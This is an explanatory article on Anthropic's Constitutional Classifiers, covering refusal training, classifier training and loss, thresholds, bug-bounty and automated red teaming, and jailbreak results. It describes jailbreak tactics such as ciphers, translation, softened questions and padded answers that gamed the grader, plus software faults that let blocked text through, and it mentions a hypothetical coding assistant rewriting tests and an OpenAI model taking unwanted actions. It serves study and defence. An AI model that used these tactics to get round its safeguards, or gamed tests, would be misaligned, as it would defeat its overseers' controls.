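# Constitutional Classifiers and jailbreak robustness as evidence for iterative AI safety

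## What is a jailbreak, and what is meant by iterative safety?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. A safeguard is any measure in or around a model that helps prevent harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its conversations, or having staff monitor accounts. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced in February 2025 to stop people from getting help with weapons. Outsiders have attacked successive versions for thousands of hours, often for prize money, and Anthropic has rebuilt the system in response. That history is relevant to a wider dispute about iterative safety, the strategy of deploying or testing AI systems, finding their failures, and correcting those failures before a more capable system arrives.

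### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, including chemistry and microbiology, and then trains it again to behave as an assistant. In this second stage, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and a scoring system rewards the kinds of answers the developer prefers. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer adds harmful requests to the examples and makes a polite refusal the right response. Refusal training changes which requests bring out the model's earlier knowledge but does not reliably remove that knowledge, so a person who finds the right phrasing can still get at it.

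In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trace part of the weakness to training that taught models to judge the user's apparent intent, then either comply in full or refuse outright. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same hazardous technical information. It fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the other, which sounded slightly more sinister, in one sentence.

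OpenAI's remedy, built into GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward because *h* is low, so the model does best by giving as much help as the rules allow. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, a model trained this way gave safer answers to ambiguous requests than a matched model that had learned only to refuse, and did about as well on openly malicious ones. Because these prompts are requests people already send, the results are less informative about how the model would handle someone who spends a week looking for a way around its safety training.

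Refusals can also be shallow in a more literal sense, as stock phrases. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected the replies of two openly available models to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the replies to harmless requests and over 20% of the replies to harmful ones. In further experiments, they taught a model one fixed refusal and, separately, one fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both within roughly 100 training steps, which suggests that it learned the refusal much as it would learn any other fixed sentence.

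Models also easily lose what they learn this way. In one of their tests, a model with fixed refusals gave harmful answers to about 24% of test requests, and to about 87% after further training. Refusals that explained the harm in each request were more robust, but the rate of harmful answers still rose from about 11% to 70%. These results concern retraining, so they bear only indirectly on users who can only send prompts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching refusal across three models and found that none combined refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They warn against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

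Anthropic does not claim that its own training makes a model fully robust. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the filters, the company wrote that researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. It made the same point about all AI systems on the market in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its account of the successor system.

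### What a filter around the model adds

Unlike a chat model, a classifier only scores how likely a text is to belong to some category. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind the post, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers to guard a Claude model. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it midway. The team trained both on synthetic examples it generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

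An attacker now needs an input that gets the model to answer and also gets both the request and the answer past the filters. Sharma and colleagues compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every layer has holes and a harmful exchange gets through only where the holes line up. The filters add little protection if the same trick fools both them and the model.

Filters are also easier to change than the model they guard. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan with four layers: controls on who gets access, filters of this kind, slower and more thorough checks after the fact, and a procedure for spotting and patching new jailbreaks.

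Anthropic tested how much the filters contribute by running 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's own training blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised this to over 95%. The set included many of the most effective known attacks, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how the model performs in everyday use. A fixed set of prompts also cannot adapt to a defence as a person can.

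### Universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, work on one question and fail on the next. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which in effect give the user a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that "reliably bypasses LLM safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and leads the system to reveal highly detailed and specific harmful information.

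"Constitutional Classifiers" focuses on universal jailbreaks because of an argument about uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The concern is someone without expert training who wants to carry out a long scientific process. Such a person usually cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so a jailbreak helps only if it is reliable. It also has to cover most questions in the domain, because a method that works for only two steps leaves the person stuck at the third. And the answers have to be specific and detailed, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions.

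In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on deploying the filters, Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks noticeably degrade the model's abilities, and that a much less capable model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The company therefore aims mainly to limit the supply of universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. It does not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent, although the filters often block them.

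The definition of a universal jailbreak leaves some room for interpretation. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic describes the most worrying techniques as those that extract detailed and accurate answers to "the majority of questions within a domain", a lower bar than the "vast majority" in the paper. Whether testers have found a universal jailbreak can depend on which threshold is used and on how detailed the answers must be.

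The argument is also about novices. A defence against universal jailbreaks offers less protection against a trained chemist stuck at one difficult step, who may need only one good answer. Anthropic's experts told it that weapons projects often have a few bottleneck steps, but that most of the help an AI model could give lies in long processes with repeated interactions. The case for putting universal jailbreaks first rests on that second judgement.

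### Why weapons, and how release came to depend on safeguards

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons became the test case because they could cause catastrophic harm and because the knowledge behind them is also used in medicine, industry and teaching, so a developer cannot simply remove biology from a model. Sharma and colleagues expect that preventing universal jailbreaks will significantly reduce real-world risk "once these risks become substantial", so their claim is as much about future models as about the ones they tested.

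Anthropic's second reason was its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy is a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a Capability Threshold, the company must have matching safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts the relevant threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A model at that level needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which for deployment must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

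To meet that standard, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria. It had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, show through red teaming (attacks by testers invited to look for weaknesses) that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to get consistent help, and repair any breach promptly. The other criteria covered monitoring, models that run on other companies' platforms, and exemptions for trusted users. If Anthropic failed to meet the standard, it had to take interim measures, such as blocking answers in the dangerous domain, or withdraw the model if those fell short. The standard allowed for some successful jailbreaks, provided Anthropic found and fixed them quickly enough.

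Anthropic's chief executive and an internal Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard and shared the decision with its board, so those who wanted to release the model also ruled on its safeguards. However, if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it added the protections as a precaution. The filters at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug it".

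That uncertainty remained when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) credited the ASL-3 standard with driving the development of its input and output classifiers, and admitted that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, though the results did not establish that it was high. Testers can count the attacks the filters stop, but nobody has shown how much harm an unfiltered model would have caused.

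Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to keeping its filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic no longer commits to all the measures it recommends for the industry, because it says it cannot do so alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February rewrite, likewise lists the ASL-3 protections among the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do.

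### Misuse, misalignment and learning from failure

Everything so far concerns misuse, which is harm caused by a person who uses a model for a bad end, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing email that appears to come from somebody's bank. Misalignment is a different problem, in which the model itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The programmer meant no harm, and the fault lies in the goal the assistant pursued. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives misaligned AI its own threshold, with different measures from those for weapons.

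OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* clearly states the case for iterative safety and covers both problems. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. That view called for outsized caution with each early system, and the company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that developers can best make each new system safe by studying the one already in use. Release reveals failures that no laboratory would have thought to look for, developers fix them, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

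The strategy's critics include Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. Fortune (2025) reported in March that he thought the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is about the burden of proof. One can accept that developers learn from deployment and still want them to show that a system is safe enough before they deploy it.

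OpenAI has since applied the strategy to a model's own conduct. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long-running tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use, and that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI counts the episode in favour of iterative deployment, but it is judging its own method, and in this case the failures came to light while it could still pause the model.

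Anthropic used a similar cycle to develop Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against misuse, and published numbers on how they performed. It built a defence, paid outsiders to break it, studied the breaks and built another. Is success in blocking jailbreaks evidence that the same cycle will keep more capable systems safe, including misaligned ones?

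## How does a constitutional classifier decide what to block?

A Constitutional Classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the text if its score passes a set threshold. The classifier learns to score text by training on a large set of examples. The constitution determines what goes into that set and which examples count as harmful.

### The two lists

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they wrote for chemical weapons. Its short list of harmful topics covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled category. It also covers evading the export and ordering controls on these chemicals.

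The harmless list is much longer and has three groups. The first is ordinary chemistry, such as household cleaners, cooking, school experiments and even "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons. The second is everyday matters unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening tips or making a sandwich. The third is harmful requests that don't involve chemical weapons, such as forging identity documents, hacking a power grid and planning an assassination. These count as harmless here because the classifier screens only for chemical weapons, and the guarded model's own refusal training has to deal with other harmful requests.

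Several harmless entries, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program, use words from the harmful list. Presumably the team wanted to keep the classifier from treating words like "purify" and "release" as signs of danger in themselves. In their announcement of the system, Sharma and colleagues give the example that the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

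### From rules to examples

To turn the list of categories into training data, the team used a helpful-only model, a version of Claude trained to help without also being trained to refuse. An ordinary Claude model would decline to write most of the harmful examples. The helpful-only model first writes questions that span all the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question. It still sometimes refuses, so another language model removes refusals from the output. Otherwise, the classifier would be trained on refusals labeled as harmful answers.

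The team then changed the form of each example while keeping its meaning. They translated it into other languages, paraphrased it, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), and rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also combined several of these transformations on one example. A harmful question keeps its harmful label after these changes, so the classifier gets many differently worded examples of the same forbidden content.

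In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of the training set, which dealt with biological weapons. It contained about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, all written by Claude models.

Sharma and colleagues also added to the training data a fixed pool of benign questions and answers unrelated to the constitution. Outside contractors supplied the pool, and Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations for it. The pool gives the classifier examples of ordinary use, which text generated from a list of weapons topics does not.

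### Attacks written by a model

The last ingredient was automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another. The team gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden question from the synthetic data. The model outlined a long conversation in stages, then filled in each stage. If the target model gave a harmful reply, the attack went into a pool of examples that could guide later attempts.

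Many of the "successful" attacks this produced got the target to give harmful answers that did not address the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with the helpful-only model's answers to the same questions asked directly. They balanced these with a nearly equal number of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. They did not always use this material, and when they did, it made up less than 2% of the training examples.

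Its value is unclear. The team reports that it improved the prototype, which human attackers tested in 2024. They left it out of the improved chemical-weapons system because early experiments showed that the innocent questions were too similar to the harmful categories, which made the boundary between them less clear. Most of what the improved classifiers learned therefore came from the constitution, the transformations and the benign pool.

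### The input classifier

Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic retrained for a single task. In one experiment, the team built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fast Claude model: one that had only learned to predict text, one with the usual assistant training, and one with helpful-only training. The first made the best classifier, probably because assistant training leaves a model with its own habits of judging what is dangerous, which can conflict with the constitution. For example, a model that had learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful would have to unlearn that if the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

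The input classifier receives the user's whole input inside a template that describes the task and ends with the words "The dialog was". It is trained to continue with either "harmful" or "not harmful", and the probability of the harmful continuation is the score.

The template also instructs the model to flag any attempt to set up a cipher or private language, whatever the content. The output classifier receives only the answer, so an answer in a code that the user set up earlier may look like nonsense or like something innocent. The input classifier covers this gap by blocking the set-up, but it also blocks somebody who wants to invent a secret alphabet with a child. In the 2026 system, Anthropic dealt with the gap more directly by replacing the two filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question.

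### Why the output classifier scores every token

Chat models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the user sees the answer as it is written. A filter that checks only the complete answer therefore acts after the user has read it, unless the whole answer is held back until it passes, which leaves the user waiting at an empty screen. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes an openly available filter, notes that most open filters at the time worked only on finished answers and so could hardly intervene during generation.

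*SentGuard* (2026) describes an intermediate option, a filter that runs once per sentence and releases only text it has already checked. The argument for this is that a filter running on every token runs far more often and often has to judge half-finished phrases. Sharma and colleagues chose to compute a new score at every token, storing the classifier's intermediate calculations so that each new token adds only a little computation.

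To get a score at each token, the researchers gave the output classifier a value head, a small extra layer that turns the classifier's internal state into one number. In their comparison, classifiers that finished a sentence, as the input classifier does, outperformed classifiers with value heads on both inputs and outputs. The gap was smaller for outputs, and the researchers accepted it because a value head makes streaming much simpler to build.

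Stopping an answer midway doesn't help if the user has already seen the harmful part. To measure how often this could happen, the team took about 10,000 answers that jailbreak attempts had drawn from the model. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts when it judged complete texts. For the cases that the output classifier caught, the team cut each answer at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and had a language model compare the text before the cut with an unguarded answer. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The system never blocked another 3.3%, so something harmful could have reached the user in at most about 4.5% of attempts. This estimate depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as harmful.

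### The training loss

Training adjusts a model to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. For the output classifier, the loss on an answer of *n* tokens is

*L* = *λN* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ

*N* is the next-token-prediction loss, the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the text. It is meant to stop the classifier from fitting its training labels too closely, and *λ* sets its weight.

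Each *Bₜ* is a binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions. At token *t*, the classifier has processed only the first *t* tokens, called a prefix, and estimates the probability *pₜ* that the complete answer will be harmful. If the complete answer is harmless, *Bₜ* = −ln(1 − *pₜ*). If it is harmful, *Bₜ* = −ln(*pₜ*). The penalty is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Every prefix has the same label as the complete answer, so the classifier learns to predict whether an unfinished answer will turn out to be harmful.

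The remaining choice is whether *pₜ* should be the direct score *dₜ*, which the value head produces at token *t*, or the cumulative maximum *mₜ*, the highest direct score up to and including that token. The direct score is simpler, and training runs smoothly because each token gets its own correction. But it does not match how the system works in use, where a single high score stops the answer even if later scores are low. The cumulative maximum matches that behaviour, but only the highest-scoring token gets corrected, which can make training unstable.

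Sharma and colleagues move gradually from one to the other:

*pₜ* = (1 − *ω*) × *dₜ* + *ω* × *mₜ*

The weight *ω* starts at 0, so training begins with direct scores. It rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which only the cumulative maximum counts.

When the half-trained classifier reads a harmless sentence from a mustard recipe, "Crush the seeds, then add vinegar", its harm score might rise at "seeds", perhaps because some toxins come from seeds, and then fall as the sentence goes on. The scores below are invented for illustration and treat each word as one token.

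| Word | Direct score | Penalty | Cumulative maximum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crush | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| seeds | 0.40 | 0.511 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| then | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| add | 0.20 | 0.223 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| vinegar | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| Total | | 1.30 | | 2.25 |

With direct scores, the loss for the sentence is 1.30, and the lower scores after "seeds" help reduce it. With the cumulative maximum, the loss is 2.25, because the mistake at "seeds" counts four times, once for each word from there to the end. Halfway through the shift, when *ω* is 0.5, the loss is 1.74. Late training therefore concentrates on the false alarm itself, which is the error that matters in use. If the threshold were 0.35, the system would cut the recipe off at the third word, before the low score at "vinegar" could help.

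When an answer is harmful, the same rule adds no penalty if later tokens look harmless, because the maximum stays up once the score has risen.

### The trouble with ambiguous openings

Giving every prefix the same label as the whole answer has a known weakness. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one goes on to give weapons instructions and the other stays harmless. The shared paragraph is labelled "harmful" in the first case and "harmless" in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the classifier minimizes its average penalty by scoring the paragraph 0.5. In their 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues treat this as a defect, since nothing in the paragraph is harmful. They adopted a different loss, which gives such openings almost no weight, for the classifiers in that system that use less compute.

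Other developers disagree about whether it is a defect. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a filter that deliberately forecasts the harmfulness of likely continuations. It reports more on-time interventions and fewer missed unsafe answers than a comparable filter trained to find the point where harm begins. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, take the opposite approach. Their filter also learns from a constitution, but they label each token safe until the passage where the harm starts and unsafe from there on. They also report better results than other streaming filters. Each team chose its own tests and comparison filters, so these results don't settle which way of labelling is better.

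Lenin and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such filters, found a problem relevant to the 2025 design. In their first training set, nearly 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. Their filter receives both the question and the answer, and it had learned to classify mostly by the question. Given pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They fixed much of this with 106,043 further examples built around the filter's mistakes.

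The 2025 output classifier could not use this shortcut because it never receives the question. Its training data also contained harmful and harmless answers to the same questions from the start. However, withholding the question left the gap that the cipher rule is meant to cover.

### Setting the thresholds

Each of the two classifiers needs a cut-off score. If it is too low, chemistry students get refusals, and if it is too high, attacks get through. For the improved system, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two cut-offs, discarded those that led to too many refusals of harmless requests, and chose the remaining combination that caught the most jailbreaks.

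The classifiers had to stay within three limits on refusals. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded system. On single-turn WildChat requests, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests the system blocks) could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

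The team first set a limit on refusals, then made the classifier as robust as it could within that limit. The earlier prototype, which was designed to put robustness first, had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Any report of the share of attacks a classifier blocks is therefore incomplete without its refusal rate.

This procedure may also slightly overstate the improved system's performance. The team chose the thresholds using its own collection of jailbreak attempts, and the paper's wording suggests that this collection included the attacks held out from training for the main test. The effect is probably small because the team had only two numbers to adjust.

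### Which layer stops the attacks

The team also measured what each layer contributes by testing four set-ups on a random 10% of the queries that human attackers had sent during the prototype's red teaming. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained at least half as much harmful detail as a helpful-only model gives when asked the question directly.

About 16% of the queries succeeded against the helpful-only model, which had no safeguards. Refusal training reduced this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

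The unprotected helpful-only model was graded as resisting 84% of attacks, probably because the attackers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers until they were asking for something different and milder. The model answers the milder question, and the grader, which looks for the details of the original, finds less than half of them. The same drift spoiled much of the automated red teaming. The remaining 16% therefore measures how many attempts still asked for the forbidden thing, and it is the right baseline for the other three figures. The two classifiers together stopped about 96% of the attempts that got past refusal training.

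This 14% is the share of attacks that *succeeded*, whereas the 14% for the machine-written prompts was the share that Claude's own training *blocked*. The baselines differ because the team kept only the machine-written prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, but did not filter the human queries this way.

The output classifier's contribution is harder to judge. The team reports what it adds to the input classifier, a cut from 2% to 0.5%, but no result for the output classifier alone. The test also replayed old queries. If the attackers had faced only an input classifier, they would have spent their time on it, and the 2% might well have been higher.

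### Bigger classifiers, more data and the harmless list

To test the effect of model size, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger models caught more attacks. For input classification, they also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack missing from the training data. Training on more examples improved performance substantially, and a wider range of transformations generally helped too. These results are convenient for Anthropic because a developer can buy size and data, but a bigger classifier also costs more to run on every conversation.

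The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, but this isn't good evidence that they generalise very well. The team offers two other explanations. The attacks were unfamiliar as inputs, but the answers they produced may not have been unusual. Many of the unfamiliar attacks also damaged the model's abilities, so its answers were odd in ways that were probably easier to spot.

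The harmless list turned out to matter as much as anything on the harmful side. When the team trained classifiers without the examples generated from it, and kept only the fixed pool of benign text, robustness fell sharply. They put the gain from including the list at over 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because they affect where the team can set the threshold for blocking. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the team has to raise its threshold to avoid refusing too many of them, and more attacks get through. A classifier that cleanly separates school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a lower threshold at the same refusal rate.

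Leaving out any one of the three harmless groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In early experiments, the team looked for topics on which a classifier refused too much, added them to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced false alarms. This is a small version of the cycle of finding and fixing errors that iterative safety depends on. The errors are easy to find here because harmless requests are plentiful and nobody is trying to hide the errors.

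### Why training on past attacks was not enough

Developers of leading chat models, including Anthropic, routinely collect successful jailbreaks and train their models to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues report that this training leaves models open to several known universal jailbreaks. In their early experiments, training a model against successful attacks did not carry over reliably to new settings. A model that had learned to refuse a kind of harmful request in ordinary prose could still comply when a similar request came up in computer code.

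They give no numbers for this and call the experiments preliminary, so the finding helps explain their choice but is weak evidence for a general rule. They had also tried the simplest alternative, instructing an existing model to act as a filter. Adding worked examples to the instructions improved the filter, and adding more improved it further. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 32 examples was less robust than a pair of classifiers trained from the smaller Haiku model.

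Training on past attacks teaches a model about tricks that people have already found. A constitution instead specifies the content to block, and the pipeline then generates examples of that content in as many forms as the team can think of.

The training data still includes known jailbreaks, because the transformations and the automated attacks both draw on published ones. To test whether the classifiers had learned anything beyond those, the team set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training transformations. Some of these techniques were entirely new, and some were aimed specifically at systems with classifiers. The improved system blocked over 95% of these held-out attacks, though Anthropic's own team compiled them.

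## What happened when people were paid to break the first system?

For a more independent test, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype in 2024. They found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack another version, and participants found a universal jailbreak within a week.

### The bug bounty

A bug bounty is an offer of money to outsiders who report flaws in a system. Anthropic ran this one for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Claude model, scored applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. The group included university professors, contractors who test language models for a living and some newcomers, but most had tried to jailbreak a model before.

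Participants all received the same ten questions about CBRN weapons, which Anthropic had chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous. They tried to find one jailbreak that would get the guarded model to answer all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It described the system's design to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once. However, the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was stricter than any product could be.

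Sharma and colleagues counted 183 people as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The team estimated the hours worked by dividing the usage logs into fixed time slots and counting every slot in which a person sent a query. To set the slot length, it asked participants how long they had worked, paid them $50 whatever they answered, and picked the length that best fitted the 69 replies.

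The estimated total was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually quotes is the bottom of that range. The team acknowledges that people may have exaggerated their hours, which would make the estimate too high. Automated queries matter less, because excluding those that arrived faster than a person could send them changed the total by under 150 hours.

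Participants filed 113 reports. The team set aside 28 because they were not applicable, attacked the wrong subject or had a later version, which left 85 to analyse. No report answered all ten questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the team required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, although the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

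One report had seemed to answer everything, but the team investigated and found a fault in the software around the classifiers. The fault could let through up to 128 tokens (very roughly a hundred words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably do not count this as a failure of the classifier, though a user of a real product with the same fault would still have received the text. They conclude that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

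### Marking answers against a checklist

The team used rubric grading to decide whether an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. It first collected five answers to each question from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the key facts in each answer by topic, then merged the five lists into one checklist of the topics that most of the answers shared. Another model counted how many of those topics a submitted answer covered.

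Even the helpful-only model usually covers only about two-thirds of its own checklist, so the standard is its average score, *α*, and not the full list. The two tests that used this method had different pass marks:

- bug bounty: *α*/2, rounded up
- automated test: *α*/4, rounded up, and never less than 2

One bounty question had a checklist of 12 topics, and unguarded answers covered 9.2 of them on average. An answer had to cover at least half that many to pass, which meant five topics. The automated test's rule would have required only three, but that test also had a language model read the question and the marked answer and confirm that the answer addressed the question. The bounty had no such check.

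Some attacks make the model answer in a disguised form, such as another language or a code. In the automated test, a language model first put these answers into plain English. Bounty participants had to supply the plain version themselves, along with message numbers so that Anthropic could confirm from its records that the model had produced the answer.

Grading by checklist gives an answer credit for containing the right facts, even if a reader couldn't follow it and get a result. Participants soon took advantage of this.

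### Beating the grader instead of the filters

Sharma and colleagues found two main strategies in the highest-scoring reports. Some participants asked a milder question on a related subject, and others drew out answers so long that they covered more of the checklist. On the question with 12 topics, one answer scored 8 without ever naming the dangerous substance, though the team's reviewers judged it less useful for causing harm than an unguarded answer. None of the successful reports used the best-known universal jailbreaks, which keep the harmful request explicit. The team's explanation is that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the grader.

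If this is right, the half-detail scores overstate how much harmful help people obtained. The hours also overstate how hard people attacked the classifiers, because they spent some of that time on the checklist. The payment rule gave them little reason to do otherwise, since an answer with half the detail already qualified for payment. The paper says that "many" high-scoring answers were hollow in this way and prints two examples, but it doesn't say how many of the nine best reports were.

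Whether those nine reports count as universal jailbreaks also depends on the definition. They don't meet Anthropic's bounty definition, which required all ten answers. They would come close to meeting the looser definition in Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, if an answer with half the detail an unguarded model would give counts as detailed.

On the day the paper came out, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection (Willison, 2025). Anthropic would presumably reply that novices need help with nearly every step. But the results partly support Willison. More than 30 reports got at least half the detail on the easiest question, compared with four on the hardest, so the protection was much weaker for someone who needed only the easy answer.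 The team recommends choosing test questions that a real attacker would need answered.

### How much a partial answer is worth

Sharma and colleagues tried to put a number on the value of incomplete help with a simple model of a scientific process. The process has *N* steps, and a person must complete all of them. The person completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time with less than that. For the guarded system, the team used its most successful participant, who got full detail on six questions out of ten, and assumed half the detail on the other four. The chance of completing a single step is then

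0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing each step is 0.95 with an unguarded model and 0.77 with the classifiers. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the whole process is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with them, a reduction of about 36,000 times. The team drew random samples from the model instead of multiplying averages, and reports a median reduction of about 100,000 times.

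These figures depend heavily on the number of steps. For a ten-step process, the same arithmetic gives about 60% without the classifiers and 7% with them, only about an eightfold reduction. The model also assumes that one failed step ends the attempt, whereas a person can ask again or look in a textbook. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and call the model illustrative. Their estimate of what an attacker could get is generous in other ways, since it takes the best result from more than a hundred people who had a grader to help them. The model gives good reason to think that patchy answers are much less useful than complete ones, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much less.

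### The automated test

For the automated test, the team built a set of attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The set combined published jailbreak techniques, attacks the team had found while testing its own prototypes, and changes to the text such as translation.

The improved classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their post, Sharma and colleagues report that 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The paper gives almost the same figures for the held-out attacks, so it is unclear whether the full system did worse on techniques it had not been trained on.

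About 440 of the 10,000 prompts (4.4%, or one in 23) still worked. That would be a low barrier for someone with a script and plenty of time if nobody were watching the account. More reassuringly, no single transformation got answers to all ten questions, but the test covers only techniques that the team already had in its collection.

### One week in February

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced the classifiers, Anthropic opened a public demo. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported the same day that a fault in the interface was letting people move up levels without jailbreaking the model. As in the bounty, an apparent success came from the software around the classifiers.

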